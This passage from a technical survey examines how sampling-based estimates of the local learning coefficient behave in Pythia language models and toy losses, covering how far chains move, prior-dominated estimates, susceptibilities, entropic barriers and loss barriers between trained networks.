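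| Sampler settings | Distance moved | Chains ending inside the region | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, h = 0.00001, τ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, h = 0.00001, τ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| γ = 100, h = 0.0001, τ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, h = 0.0001, τ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| γ = 0.012 to 0.1, τ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 1,000,000, h = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

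The noise determined these distances. Nearly tripling τ left them unchanged, and the earlier formula for a chain with no loss predicts that the larger step size would move a chain 2.32 times as far, which matches the ratio in the table. The formula also implies a typical weight size of about 0.013 in these cases. At γ = 100, a chain long enough to reach its target distribution would spread by 0.1 per weight, nearly eight times that size, so longer chains would have ended even farther away.

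At γ = 100, 21 to 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, depending on the setting. With the smaller step size, the median was −172 at τ = 636 and −544 at τ = 1,700, so the average loss along the chain was about 0.3 below its starting value in both cases. Pythia-1B was trained on general text and had not minimized the loss on bracket strings, so the gradient steps in effect trained it on the task. This changed its predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence from the original model of at least 1.56 nats, or 78 times the limit.

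A stronger pull keeps the chain close but leaves the loss with almost no influence. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the weights' movement to 0.05 of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000. The cases in the table would need about 2.4 million, because those chains moved 0.078 at γ = 1 million. At a radius of 0.05 and τ = 636, the quadratic formula gives a curvature threshold of 0.63 in RMS units. In the heads that Ji and colleagues measured most closely, the curvatures of each head sum to between 0.07 and 0.16 at the final checkpoint, so no single direction can reach the threshold and the draws are prior-dominated.

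Raising τ would bring the loss back into play, but also the convergence failures described in the previous section.

### Drawing from the region directly

Ji and colleagues therefore discard draws that fall outside the region instead of tuning a chain to stay inside it. They draw 128 random directions from a Gaussian of a chosen radius and use each with both signs. They weight each remaining draw by exp(−τK), where K is its KL divergence from the checkpoint. The estimate is τ times the weighted average of K. The draws are independent, so there is no step size or burn-in to choose, and the same draws can be used at every temperature.

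The limits exclude very little at small radii. For a panel of 33 components at all 154 checkpoints, every draw was inside the region in 98.3% of cases at a radius of 0.05, 88.5% at 0.1, and 17.9% at 0.4.

The method works only when τ times the spread of K is below about 1. Beyond that, a few draws carry nearly all the weight and the average becomes unreliable. About 55% of the combinations of component, checkpoint, radius and temperature passed the checks, and in those the weighted draws still looked much like the original Gaussian. The method guarantees a local measurement, but the estimates that pass the checks still depend mostly on the prior.

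### Curvature and what lies beyond it

To find out what such an estimate contains, Ji and colleagues calculate it twice on the same draws, once with the actual loss and once with its quadratic approximation. The difference between the two is the part that curvature cannot explain. For draws of radius r, the average loss is

r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms

where A is half the sum of the curvatures. Using every direction with both signs cancels the odd powers. The number B, the quartic coefficient, is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola and negative if it levels off. Comparing the average loss K̄ at two radii isolates it:

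B ≈ [K̄(r) − 4K̄(r/2)] / (¾r⁴)

In a prior-dominated estimate, the curvature part is τr²A and the quartic part is τr⁴B. The excess over curvature, measured as the ratio of the quartic part to the curvature part, is r²B/A. It does not depend on temperature and quadruples when the radius r doubles.

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues measured this excess by running carefully checked chains on three MLPs and four heads at six checkpoints. The table gives the range at τ = 1,000. Its second column comes from independent draws for the same seven components at all 154 checkpoints.

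| Radius | Cases with every draw inside the region | Excess, MLPs | Excess, heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | Within 1.2% of zero | Within 1.2% of zero |
| 0.15 | 66% | −2.1% to 8.6% | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 19% | −12.8% to 44.1% | 2.0% to 10.5% |

The paper's text gives an excess of 30 to 60% for MLPs at the largest radius, but the highest tabulated value is 44.1%, for the third-layer MLP at step 2,000, where A is 0.053 and B is 0.190. The quartic term alone predicts an excess of 8.1% at a radius of 0.15, close to the measured 7.6%. At 0.4 it predicts 57%, more than the measured 44.1%, so further terms must be reducing the excess. Some of the MLP draws at this radius had left the region, with KL divergences of up to 0.05 nats.

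The excess also changes during training. For the first-layer MLP at a radius of 0.4, it was −13% at initialization, 34% at step 2,000 and 3% at the end. A temporary rise would therefore appear in measurements over a wide neighborhood but not over a narrow one. This effect is modest compared with the change in curvature, since the sum of the curvatures in a typical component fell by a factor of about nine during training before rising again.

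For high temperatures, where weighting the draws fails, Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints and put it into the quadratic formula. The results kept growing with τr² because no gap separated the steep, constrained directions from the flat ones. With such a gap, they would have leveled off once τr² was large enough to count all the constrained directions. The tenfold increases in τr² ending at 100,000 and at a million each multiplied the typical estimate by about four, and the next two multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4.

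Higher-order terms hardly affected this. At τr² = 10,000, the quartic correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate. So within the region, and over the whole range examined, the LLC estimate for these components depended on the chosen radius and temperature.

### Agreement with the circuit

An estimate that depends on its settings can still rank components correctly. At the final checkpoint, with a radius of 0.1 and τ = 1,000, the ranking of the 144 components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by ablation effect (0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs). The LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.997 with the sum of the curvatures, so the two are nearly interchangeable at this setting.

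Ji and colleagues also found that changes in a component's curvature sum from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its ablation effect. The typical correlation was 0.51 after adjustment for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median over all components, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model.

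Curvature along the direction that scales a component's output up or down did much better. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect. This is partly expected, since ablation scales the same output to zero.

Measuring components one at a time can miss their joint effect, as it did for the eight heads of the first layer. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the bracket score by 2.80, while the separate effects of removing each one added up to only 0.08, because the heads can compensate for one another. Changes in their summed curvature tracked the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

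The result was weaker for pairs of components. A measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to another was correlated with the pair's interaction when both were ablated together. The correlation was typically 0.14 to 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

### Which rankings survive a change of radius

Ji and colleagues halved and doubled the radius and the temperature for 18 components. The table compares the new estimates on bracket strings with the original ones.

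| Change | Rank correlation with the original | Typical ratio to the original | Ratio if prior-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the radius | 0.992 | 0.253 | 0.25 |
| Twice the radius | 0.975 | 3.86 | 4 |
| Half of τ | 0.994 | 0.507 | 0.5 |
| Twice τ | 0.990 | 1.95 | 2 |

On bracket contexts taken from natural text, the rankings were identical to three decimals.

The last column shows why the rankings held. When the prior dominates, changing the radius or the temperature multiplies every component's estimate by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The test confirms that the prior dominated these estimates and that the sampler was working properly, but it does not show that the rankings would hold if the radius or temperature changed enough that the prior no longer dominated.

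The calculated curvatures allow this comparison, and the results change with τr². For the 26 circuit components, changes in the curvature sum had a correlation of 0.56 with changes in ablation effect. When τr² was a million, the estimate was closer to a count of constrained directions, and the correlation fell to 0.09. For the other 118 components, it fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the loss already constrains, which raises the sum of the curvatures but adds few directions to the count. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about when the circuit forms under the two settings.

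Changing the units of the weights also changed the ranking. Ji and colleagues repeated the final-checkpoint measurement using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 for every weight, instead of 0.1 times each tensor's RMS size. Agreement with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.861 on bracket strings and from 0.16 to 0.561 on natural text. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.722 on bracket strings.

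Ji and colleagues point out that this experiment changed both the units and the overall scale. The units probably account for most of the difference, because a spread of 0.001 is about 0.08 of the typical weight size in the displacement test, which is close to 0.1. Both sets of estimates also followed their own curvature sums almost perfectly, and when that holds, changing only the scale does not change the order. The higher agreement does not make the raw units correct, because ablation effect is only one standard for judging a component's importance.

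### What the far-ranging chains still tracked

The τ = 1.77 row of the displacement table uses the settings of a much larger sweep, in which Ji and colleagues produced 49,588 estimates for single components, whole layers and the full model. At these settings, the loss has little influence on the chain's path. Removing the loss gradient raised the full model's average loss at the final checkpoint from 10.56 to 11.59. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 possible tokens would give 10.83, so the model had lost essentially all its predictive ability in both chains.

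Even so, the full-model estimate rose smoothly during training. Its correlation with the negative of the unperturbed model's loss was 0.989 for two bracket types and 0.991 for four. The subtraction in the estimator, τ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*)), explains this. If the perturbed network's loss is about equally high at every checkpoint, the estimate is approximately a constant minus τL(w*), so it rises whenever the trained model improves. With the constant that best fits the four-type data, the estimate would rise from about −0.6 for a model that guesses uniformly to about 5.0 for the final model, whether or not the geometry near w* changed.

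From step 2,000 onward, a constant perturbed loss accounts for less of the variation in the estimate, only 18% with two bracket types and 49% with four.

Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal activations, and used the probe's accuracy to track how the model learned this feature. For single components, the far-ranging estimates rose and fell with the probe's accuracy, with a typical correlation of 0.75, or 0.60 after removing the overall time trend. The corresponding correlations for ablation effects were 0.15 and 0.02. Between adjacent checkpoints, however, the correlation for the far-ranging estimates was only 0.05, so they followed the broad course of learning but not its timing.

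Part of this agreement comes from weight size. The same absolute displacement disturbs a component with small weights more than one with large weights. After adjustment for time and loss, the inverse of weight size alone had a correlation of 0.51 with the probe. Adding weight size to the adjustments lowered the correlation for the far-ranging estimates from 0.605 to 0.456 with four bracket types. With two bracket types, the correlation after this added adjustment was 0.237.

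The far-ranging estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with the quartic coefficient and −0.07 with the curvature sum. They therefore seem to reflect how fast the loss rises well away from w*. That may be worth measuring, but it is not the LLC of the trained weights. It is also not very informative about an individual component's role, because the quartic coefficients of different components rose and fell together during training.

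### Published measurements in language models

The study covers one model and one synthetic task, and its displacement test used short chains. On natural text, where the study did not identify a circuit, the agreement between LLC estimates and ablation effects was 0.16, based on 177 scored positions. The negative estimates may be specific to the task, because sampling with text like the training data starts much closer to a minimum of the loss, so the chains have less room to lower it.

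The distances are more likely to carry over, because the noise and the pull determined them. For example, Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B give a radius of 0.058. Ji and colleagues found typical weight sizes of roughly 0.013 to 0.024 in Pythia-1B. If the weights in Pythia-6.9B are about as large, this radius is two to four times the typical weight size, though a short chain might not travel that far.

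In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. For quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. Urdshals and colleagues present the comparison as an independent check on the estimates.

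This check is useful, but a prior-dominated estimate could also pass it. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing s raises a quadratic loss by about s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian, and a prior-dominated estimate is proportional to the same trace. The number of bits needed would then grow logarithmically with the estimate rather than linearly, but these two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

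Other studies use the same kind of sampling to calculate susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the network responds when one token of the training data counts slightly more. Researchers estimate a susceptibility as the negative of the covariance, over the sampled weights, between two quantities: the average loss when only that component's weights vary, and the loss on the token relative to the average loss.

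If the draws are prior-dominated, w* minimizes the average loss and both losses are quadratic, the susceptibility is

−(r⁴/2) · trace(HM)

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the component's weights, and M is the token's own Hessian minus H. Within the quadratic range, doubling the radius multiplies every susceptibility by 16 but leaves the pattern across tokens and components unchanged. Outside that range, higher-order terms can change the pattern. The distance the chains move therefore also matters for susceptibilities, which Ji and colleagues did not measure.

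*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses, such as exponents in formulas or words that start sentences. Some of this structure could come from how token losses vary together under random changes to the weights, rather than from how the loss shapes the sampling.

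Two checks give Gordon and colleagues good evidence that the clusters reflect real patterns in how the models process text. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different method for finding patterns in a network's activations, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Neither check shows whether the clusters describe the immediate surroundings of w*.

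Retraining is the most direct test of whether susceptibilities are useful. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to find the tokens that most strongly engage a model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They then changed how the circuit formed by reweighting those tokens in training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports a similar success with a network that learns to generate grids containing a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities indicated that the network would learn this faster from sparser grids, and retraining confirmed it.

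The grid experiment used γ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 1.4, and a second experiment, on colliding particles, used γ = 1, which gives a radius of 1. The checks required the loss to rise and level off, as mentioned earlier, without large spikes, and to settle at the same value in independent chains. A chain could pass all of these checks even if it had destroyed the network's predictions. The paper does not report how far the weights moved, and it lists the lack of a systematic study of sampler settings as a limitation. Successful retraining shows that the measurements can guide the choice of data, but not that the draws were local.

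Software for these measurements leaves the choice of radius to the user. An earlier version of the *DevInterp* page described LLC estimation as "currently more of an art than a science", and the page for version 2.0 warns that all sampling is sensitive to its settings. Making the radius as small as possible can also give unreliable results. In tests on the loss u²v² with radii of 0.5 or less, Cai got values that rose and fell irregularly as the radius changed, and attributed this to the tight pull toward the center interacting with the slope, the step size and incomplete exploration. Cai recommends stating the radius and checking whether a trend persists over a useful range of radii. For a language model, the distance moved relative to weight size and the KL divergence from the original predictions would also show whether the model still behaves the same way within that range.

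## Which low-loss solutions a sampler can reach

A sampler that starts at the trained weights w* measures only the solutions it reaches. Whether it reaches another low-loss solution depends on the loss between w* and that solution, the shape of the neighborhood and the length of the chain. Many chains stay close to w*, but this alone does not show that a barrier surrounds it. Numbers below without a named source are hand calculations.

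### What it means for two solutions to be connected

For a given loss threshold and neighborhood, two weight settings lie in the same basin if a continuous path joins them that stays inside the neighborhood and never exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold or enlarging the neighborhood can merge basins but cannot split them. A Gaussian pull and a weight decay prior have no boundary, so they change how much probability each solution gets but not which solutions are connected.

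Theorists usually leave out the neighborhood and study every weight setting with a loss below the threshold. The survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna's result that the low-loss regions of ReLU networks with a single hidden layer are asymptotically connected. The result does not extend to deep networks in general.

When researchers call two solutions connected, they may mean any of three things:

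- A low-loss path joins them somewhere in weight space.
- A low-loss path joins them inside the neighborhood.
- A chain of practical length travels from one to the other.

A chain can fail to move between two solutions joined by a low-loss path, either because the neighborhood excludes part of the path or because the chain doesn't follow it. At a low inverse temperature τ, a chain can also cross a loss barrier between solutions that no low-loss path joins. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) therefore call connectivity "a relative notion" and argue that it depends on the design of the sampler as well as on the data and the prior.

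Some pairs of solutions have no low-loss path between them. The two-weight loss (uv − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but every path between them passes through a point where uv = 0 and the loss is 1. Below a loss of 1, the two solutions lie in separate basins, whatever the neighborhood.

### A ring of solutions

The loss L = (x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The solution opposite w* = (1, 0) is (−1, 0), at distance 2. The straight line between them crosses the origin, where the loss is 1, but the loss stays at zero along the circle.

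A box with half-widths of 2.5 in x and 0.5 in y contains two 60-degree arcs of the ring but excludes the parts that join them. Inside the box, any path between the arcs must cross x = 0 at a point where the loss is at least 0.5625. At any lower threshold, the arcs are separate basins, although they belong to one valley. The box's unequal sides cause this split, since a square box centered on w* would never cut the ring in two. Making each side proportional to the size of its weight also produces unequal sides.

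A ball around w* contains a single arc of the ring, which grows with the ball's radius until it becomes the full ring at radius 2. The number of arcs depends on the shape of the valley. If the ring is stretched to three times its height in y, a ball of radius 2.5 around (1, 0) contains two separate arcs.

A Gaussian pull does not cut the ring, but it multiplies the density at angle θ by exp(−γ(1 − cos θ)), which is exp(−2γ) at the opposite point. When τ is large, about 22% of draws fall on the far half of the ring at γ = 1, but only about one in 90,000 does at γ = 10.

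With weight decay, every point on the ring has the same density because all the points are equally far from zero. The draws spread evenly around the ring, so they don't show that the trained weights are at (1, 0).

| Neighborhood | Part of the ring it contains | Connected? | Density at (−1, 0) relative to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, half-widths 2.5 and 0.5 | Two arcs of 60° | No | 1 |
| Ball, radius below 2 | One arc | Yes | 0 |
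| Gaussian pull | All of it | Yes | exp(−2γ) |
| Weight decay | All of it | Yes | 1 |

These entries describe the target distribution, which a real chain may be too short to reach. At τ = 10,000, the ring's walls have a stiffness of 80,000, so the step size must be 0.0000025 to keep its product with the stiffness at 0.2. Even with no pull, a chain then needs about four million steps to spread halfway around the ring. After 50,000 steps, it spreads by only about 20 degrees.

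The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the ring, and all four neighborhoods give an estimate close to 1/2 when τ is large. The estimate therefore does not show how much of the valley a chain has covered, or whether it missed an entire arc.

### Crossing a loss barrier

The average time to cross a barrier between two sets of solutions grows like exp(τ · barrier height). In the box, the barrier height is 0.5625, so the exponent is 5,625 at τ = 10,000 and no practical chain would cross. At τ = 20 the exponent is about 11, so a long chain could cross.

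The classical version of this law, the Eyring–Kramers formula, assumes that each solution sits at the bottom of a quadratic bowl. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) extends it to degenerate sets of solutions, provided each set is connected and bounded and the lowest route between them passes through one ordinary saddle point. The factor in front of the exponential then depends on the constant in the volume law and on the Hessian at the saddle.

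The LLC, λ, also affects the crossing time. If the multiplicity is 1, a chain takes longer to leave a degenerate set than a quadratic bowl with an equally high barrier, by a factor proportional to τ^(d/2 − λ). A chain can therefore stay near a degenerate solution for a very long time, because the region it can explore before crossing the barrier is so large.

### Entropic barriers

A chain can also fail to follow a path along which the loss never rises. Suppose the loss is ½ g(y) x². The line x = 0 is then a valley of zero loss, and g(y) sets how steep its walls are. Noise spreads x over a width proportional to 1/√(τ g(y)), which is larger where the walls are gentler. At equilibrium, the chain's density along the valley is proportional to 1/√g(y), and noise on average pushes the chain away from the narrow parts.

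In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) call this an entropic force and call a narrow stretch an entropic barrier. They write the effective potential as T ln g(y), where T is the temperature. Carrying the factor of ½ in the loss through the calculation gives (T/2) ln g(y), so the force has the same direction but half the strength.

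Raising τ narrows the valley by the same factor everywhere, so it does not weaken an entropic barrier. With only one steep direction, walls 100 times as steep lower the density by only a factor of 10. But the effects of many directions multiply, so if 1,000 directions each become 10% steeper halfway along a path, the density there is lower by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. A strong Gaussian pull weakens the barrier because it limits the spread in every direction, however steep the loss is.

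The force can even push a sampler toward one set of weights over another that computes the same function. Along the valley uv = 1, for example, the density per unit length is 2.8 times as high at (1, 1) as at (4, 0.25). Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling a network changes its curvature, but point out that SGD, the usual training method, is affected by the curvature in the actual weights.

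They tested the idea on Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They used an algorithm called AutoNEB to find low-loss paths between the trained networks. It places points along the straight line between two solutions, links neighboring points with simulated springs, and moves the points to lower the loss. It adds more points wherever the loss between neighbors is still too high.

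The loss along these paths was often lower than at the endpoints, but the curvature, measured by both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose sharply away from the endpoints. The loss dropped between the first two points and then stayed about constant while the curvature kept rising, so lower loss alone does not explain the rise. The trace estimate, unlike the largest eigenvalue, relied on an approximation that is exact only at a minimum.

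Di Carlo and colleagues then placed networks partway along a path and continued training. Ordinary SGD moved the networks off the path, so the team returned each one to the nearest point on the path after every 15 updates. With batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.02, the networks drifted back to the nearer endpoint, even though the loss increased on the way. This drift builds up over several noisy steps, so returning the networks to the path after every update would have removed it.

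Networks that started deeper inside the path took longer to return. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both add noise, shortened the return time. It grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Networks trained using Adam or SGD with Nesterov momentum returned faster than those trained using plain SGD.

These results are good evidence of a noise-driven force along the paths, but weaker evidence that the force confines a network to its endpoint, because unconstrained SGD left the path. AutoNEB also selects paths for low loss rather than low curvature, so a wider route between the same solutions may exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths could bias the results.

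A similar rise in curvature appeared along a different kind of path, the straight line between two networks that shared the early part of their training. Copies of ResNet-20 trained on the same sequence of data up to a chosen epoch, then each continued with its own data order. The later the copies separated, the lower the loss barrier between the finished networks. For some later separations, the loss barrier disappeared but the rise in curvature remained. A larger network, ResNet-110, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

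All of these experiments used SGD, whose noise differs between directions. SGLD adds equal noise in every direction, as the simple valley model assumes, so the mechanism should also affect LLC sampling. The size of the effect would depend on γ and τ. Di Carlo and colleagues emphasize that crossing an entropic barrier is possible but extremely unlikely.

### Drift toward more degenerate solutions

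The same force draws a chain toward degenerate solutions, because the low-loss region is widest around them. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies the continuous-time version of SGLD as τ goes to infinity. The chain starts exactly on a set of optima and, in the limit, cannot leave it.

Larsson divides the set of optima into strata by LLC and multiplicity. Within a stratum, the limiting chain moves randomly with a drift. It can leave only by entering a more degenerate stratum or by exiting the region under study. This suggests that the chain moves into increasingly degenerate strata until it reaches the most degenerate one it can get to by a continuous path through the optima.

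Larsson analyzes a family of losses that includes x²y⁴ from the first section. The starting point (0, 1) lies on the line x = 0, where the LLC is 1/2. The valley around this line widens toward the origin, and the chain drifts that way under a force proportional to 1/y. When the chain reaches the line y = 0, where the LLC is 1/4, it stays there, and in Larsson's limit it never leaves.

For small steps and large τ, the average number of steps to get there is about 1 divided by the step size. With τ = 100,000 and a step size of 0.000001, the step size times the stiffness is 0.2 near the starting point, and getting there takes about a million steps. After 50,000 steps, the chain has typically moved only about 0.2 and still gives an estimate near 1/2.

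A Gaussian pull toward (0, 1) opposes the drift. The density along the valley is then proportional to

y^(−2) · exp(−γ(y − 1)²/2)

For γ below 8, this increases all the way from y = 1 to the degenerate line, so the pull creates no barrier. At γ = 10, the lowest density along the way is only about 27% below the peak near the starting point. At γ = 100, it is lower than the peak by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the chain stays near the starting point for any practical length of time. For most of the range from 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend, a long chain could therefore still reach the degenerate line. How much time it then spends there depends on τ, as with the distant optima discussed earlier.

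The number of steps can change which LLC a chain estimates, as well as how precisely. A chain of moderate length may measure the LLC near w*. If a longer chain moves along the valley, its estimate approaches the smallest LLC in the connected set of optima. If the chain is long enough to cross barriers, its estimate approaches the smallest LLC in the whole neighborhood. Wider exploration therefore tends to lower the estimate, as does a larger neighborhood.

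An estimate that levels off and starts to fall much later is a possible warning sign. The chain may have found a more degenerate region, or one with a lower loss. Comparing the lowest full-dataset losses from before and after the fall began would help to tell these cases apart.

Larsson's result requires noise of equal strength in every direction and a real-analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks in general. Larsson has not proved that chains at finite τ converge to the limiting motion, or shown how the motions on different strata join into a single process. The analysis allows for weight decay, which adds a drift but keeps the same strata. The same should hold for a Gaussian pull of fixed strength.

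### Counting only the solutions that paths connect

Algorithms cannot always reach the solutions that take up most of the volume. The symmetric binary perceptron, a model of a single neuron, is an extreme example. It has N weights, each −1 or +1, and αN random input patterns. A weight setting is a solution if, for every pattern, the weighted sum of the inputs lies between −κ√N and κ√N. Finding a solution becomes harder as α increases or κ decreases.

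Almost all solutions to this problem are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing a fixed fraction of all the weights at once. Yet some algorithms that change only a few weights at a time still find solutions. *Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) explains why this is possible when α is small. It proves that a rare cluster of connected solutions stretches across almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability.

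An ordinary count of solutions does not reveal this cluster because isolated solutions vastly outnumber those in it. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, introduced a different count, the connected ensemble. It gives weight to a solution only if that solution begins a chain in which each solution lies very close to the next. The distance between neighbors shrinks toward zero while the number of links grows, so the chain approximates a path and can still cross the whole space.

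Barbier first calculated the result for chains in which each solution is directly correlated only with its immediate neighbors. At κ = 1, these chains become unstable at α ≈ 0.74. A Monte Carlo algorithm designed to target their solutions succeeded up to about the predicted limit. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) then allowed more general chains, which persist on harder problems. The last column of the table follows from a known formula for the point beyond which no solutions exist.

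| κ | Connected solutions exist up to α of about | Solutions of any kind exist up to α of about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

Between the two limits, solutions exist, but the theory gives no paths connecting them, and Barbier expects training by local changes to be hard. Where connected solutions exist, they are more robust than typical ones because their weighted sums stay farther from the bounds at ±κ√N. Solutions in the middle of a chain are more robust than those at its ends.

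An older criterion predicts that a problem is easy when its most robust solutions have other solutions at every distance from them. For larger α and κ, it predicts a wider range of easy problems than the connected ensemble does. Barbier attributes the difference to the fact that solutions can exist at every distance without a path through them. Similarly, sampling low-loss weights at many distances from a trained network's weights w* does not show that a low-loss path joins them.

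The thresholds are unproven and come from statistical physics approximations. The calculation replaces a typical value with an average, a step the results support, and simplifies the correlations between distant solutions. Binary weights also rule out the continuous valleys of an ordinary network, so the threshold values do not carry over to ordinary networks. Still, the example shows that the total volume of a set of solutions can be a poor guide to which of them an algorithm will find.

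### What a chain's behavior can establish

A chain that travels between two solutions is evidence of a path between them. If its steps are small and the loss on all the data stays below a threshold throughout, the route is close to a low-loss path inside the neighborhood. But the threshold may have to be high. A network with an LLC of 10,000 has an average excess loss of about 1 at τ = 10,000, so its chain cannot show that a path exists with excess loss far below 1.

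A chain that stays near its starting point provides much less information. On the ring, a chain covers only a small arc in 50,000 steps even with no barrier. A strong pull, an entropic barrier or a loss barrier could produce the same result. Running the chain longer and weakening the pull can rule out some explanations, but only a direct search for a path can show that a loss barrier was not the cause. An extensive search that finds no path is evidence of a loss barrier but does not prove that one exists.

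A sampler can also fail to reach good solutions that exist because of where it starts. Sommer and colleagues found that many chains in ReLU networks got stuck almost immediately when they started from random weights. Extending the warmup from 10,000 to as many as 100,000 steps almost never helped. Chains that started from trained networks avoided the problem with a warmup of only 100 steps.

Disagreement between chains is also ambiguous. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) point out that a large R-hat can mean that groups of chains have settled in different regions, that one chain is isolated, or that all the chains are mixing poorly. To separate these cases, they compute R-hat for every pair of chains and link the pairs with a low R-hat. Two or more linked groups suggest separate regions, while many isolated chains suggest poor mixing. They define a mode as a region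 that a chain does not leave in a feasible run, so a path out may still exist.

In one example, Gu and colleagues ran eight chains to fit a model of how a drug spreads through the body. The chains split into groups of five and three, with R-hat values of 8 to 18 for four of the parameters. The two groups had swapped the roles of two compartments, which leaves the predicted drug concentrations unchanged. Gu and colleagues warn that the share of chains in a group depends on where the chains started, so it does not measure the group's share of the posterior.

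Neural networks have many more symmetries of this kind, so chains can reach different weights that give the same predictions on every input. Comparing predictions instead of weights avoids this problem, but solutions with different predictions may still be connected, since a network's predictions can change along a low-loss path. In a seven-layer network, Sommer and colleagues found that chains stayed in separate regions in the first layer but moved much more freely in deeper ones, a difference that a single result for the whole network would have hidden.

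Chains on opposite arcs of the ring have a large R-hat for x but the same LLC, so their disagreement doesn't affect the LLC measurement. If chains from the same starting point settle at different LLC estimates, some may have moved to a more degenerate region, but differences in step size error or chain length could also explain the gap. Starting new chains from the final weights of the old ones, with the pull still centered on w*, would test whether the low estimates persist there and whether the chains ever return.

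## Paths between separately trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end far apart, and a chain started at one trained network has little chance of reaching the other. Researchers therefore search directly for paths between trained networks. Their results depend on which weight settings a path may pass through, much as a local measurement depends on its neighborhood. Numbers below without a named source are hand calculations.

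### The loss barrier

Let w(t) be a path that starts at network A when t = 0 and reaches network B when t = 1. The loss barrier is the largest excess of the loss along the path over a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over t of { L(w(t)) − [ (1 − t) L(A) + t L(B) ] }

Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier close to zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight segment between them does.

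*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) instead subtracts the mean of the two endpoint errors. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal error. If the loss rises steadily from 0 at A to 0.2 at B, the barrier is 0 by the formula above and 0.1 by the paper's definition.

### One pair of networks, several answers

A network with two ReLU units outputs v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x). Its target output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Network A has u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1). Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so both networks compute |x|.

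Halfway along the straight segment, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss is 1. A curved path can keep the loss lower, but u₁ must still pass through zero somewhere along it. At that point the other unit can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the loss is at least 1/2. On the best path, the maximum loss is exactly 1/2.

Adding a third, unused unit removes the barrier. Its incoming weights can be changed to match those of a working unit, and the outgoing weight can then be shifted gradually from the working unit to the new one. This leaves the original unit unused, so its incoming weights can be changed in turn. Three such moves swap the two working units while the loss stays at zero. Reordering B's units also removes the barrier, because B then coincides with A.

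| Test | Weights the path may use | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Straight path | The segment from A to B | 1 |
| Curved path, two units | All settings of the four weights | 1/2 |
| Curved path, three units | All settings of the six weights | 0 |
| Curved path, three units, limited size | Settings with no weight above 1 in size | 0 |
| Straight path after reordering | The segment from A to a reordered B | 0 |
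| Any path in a box of half-width 1 around A | B lies outside the box | No path |

A claim that two networks are connected, or that they are not, is therefore incomplete until it names the test.

### From curves to straight lines

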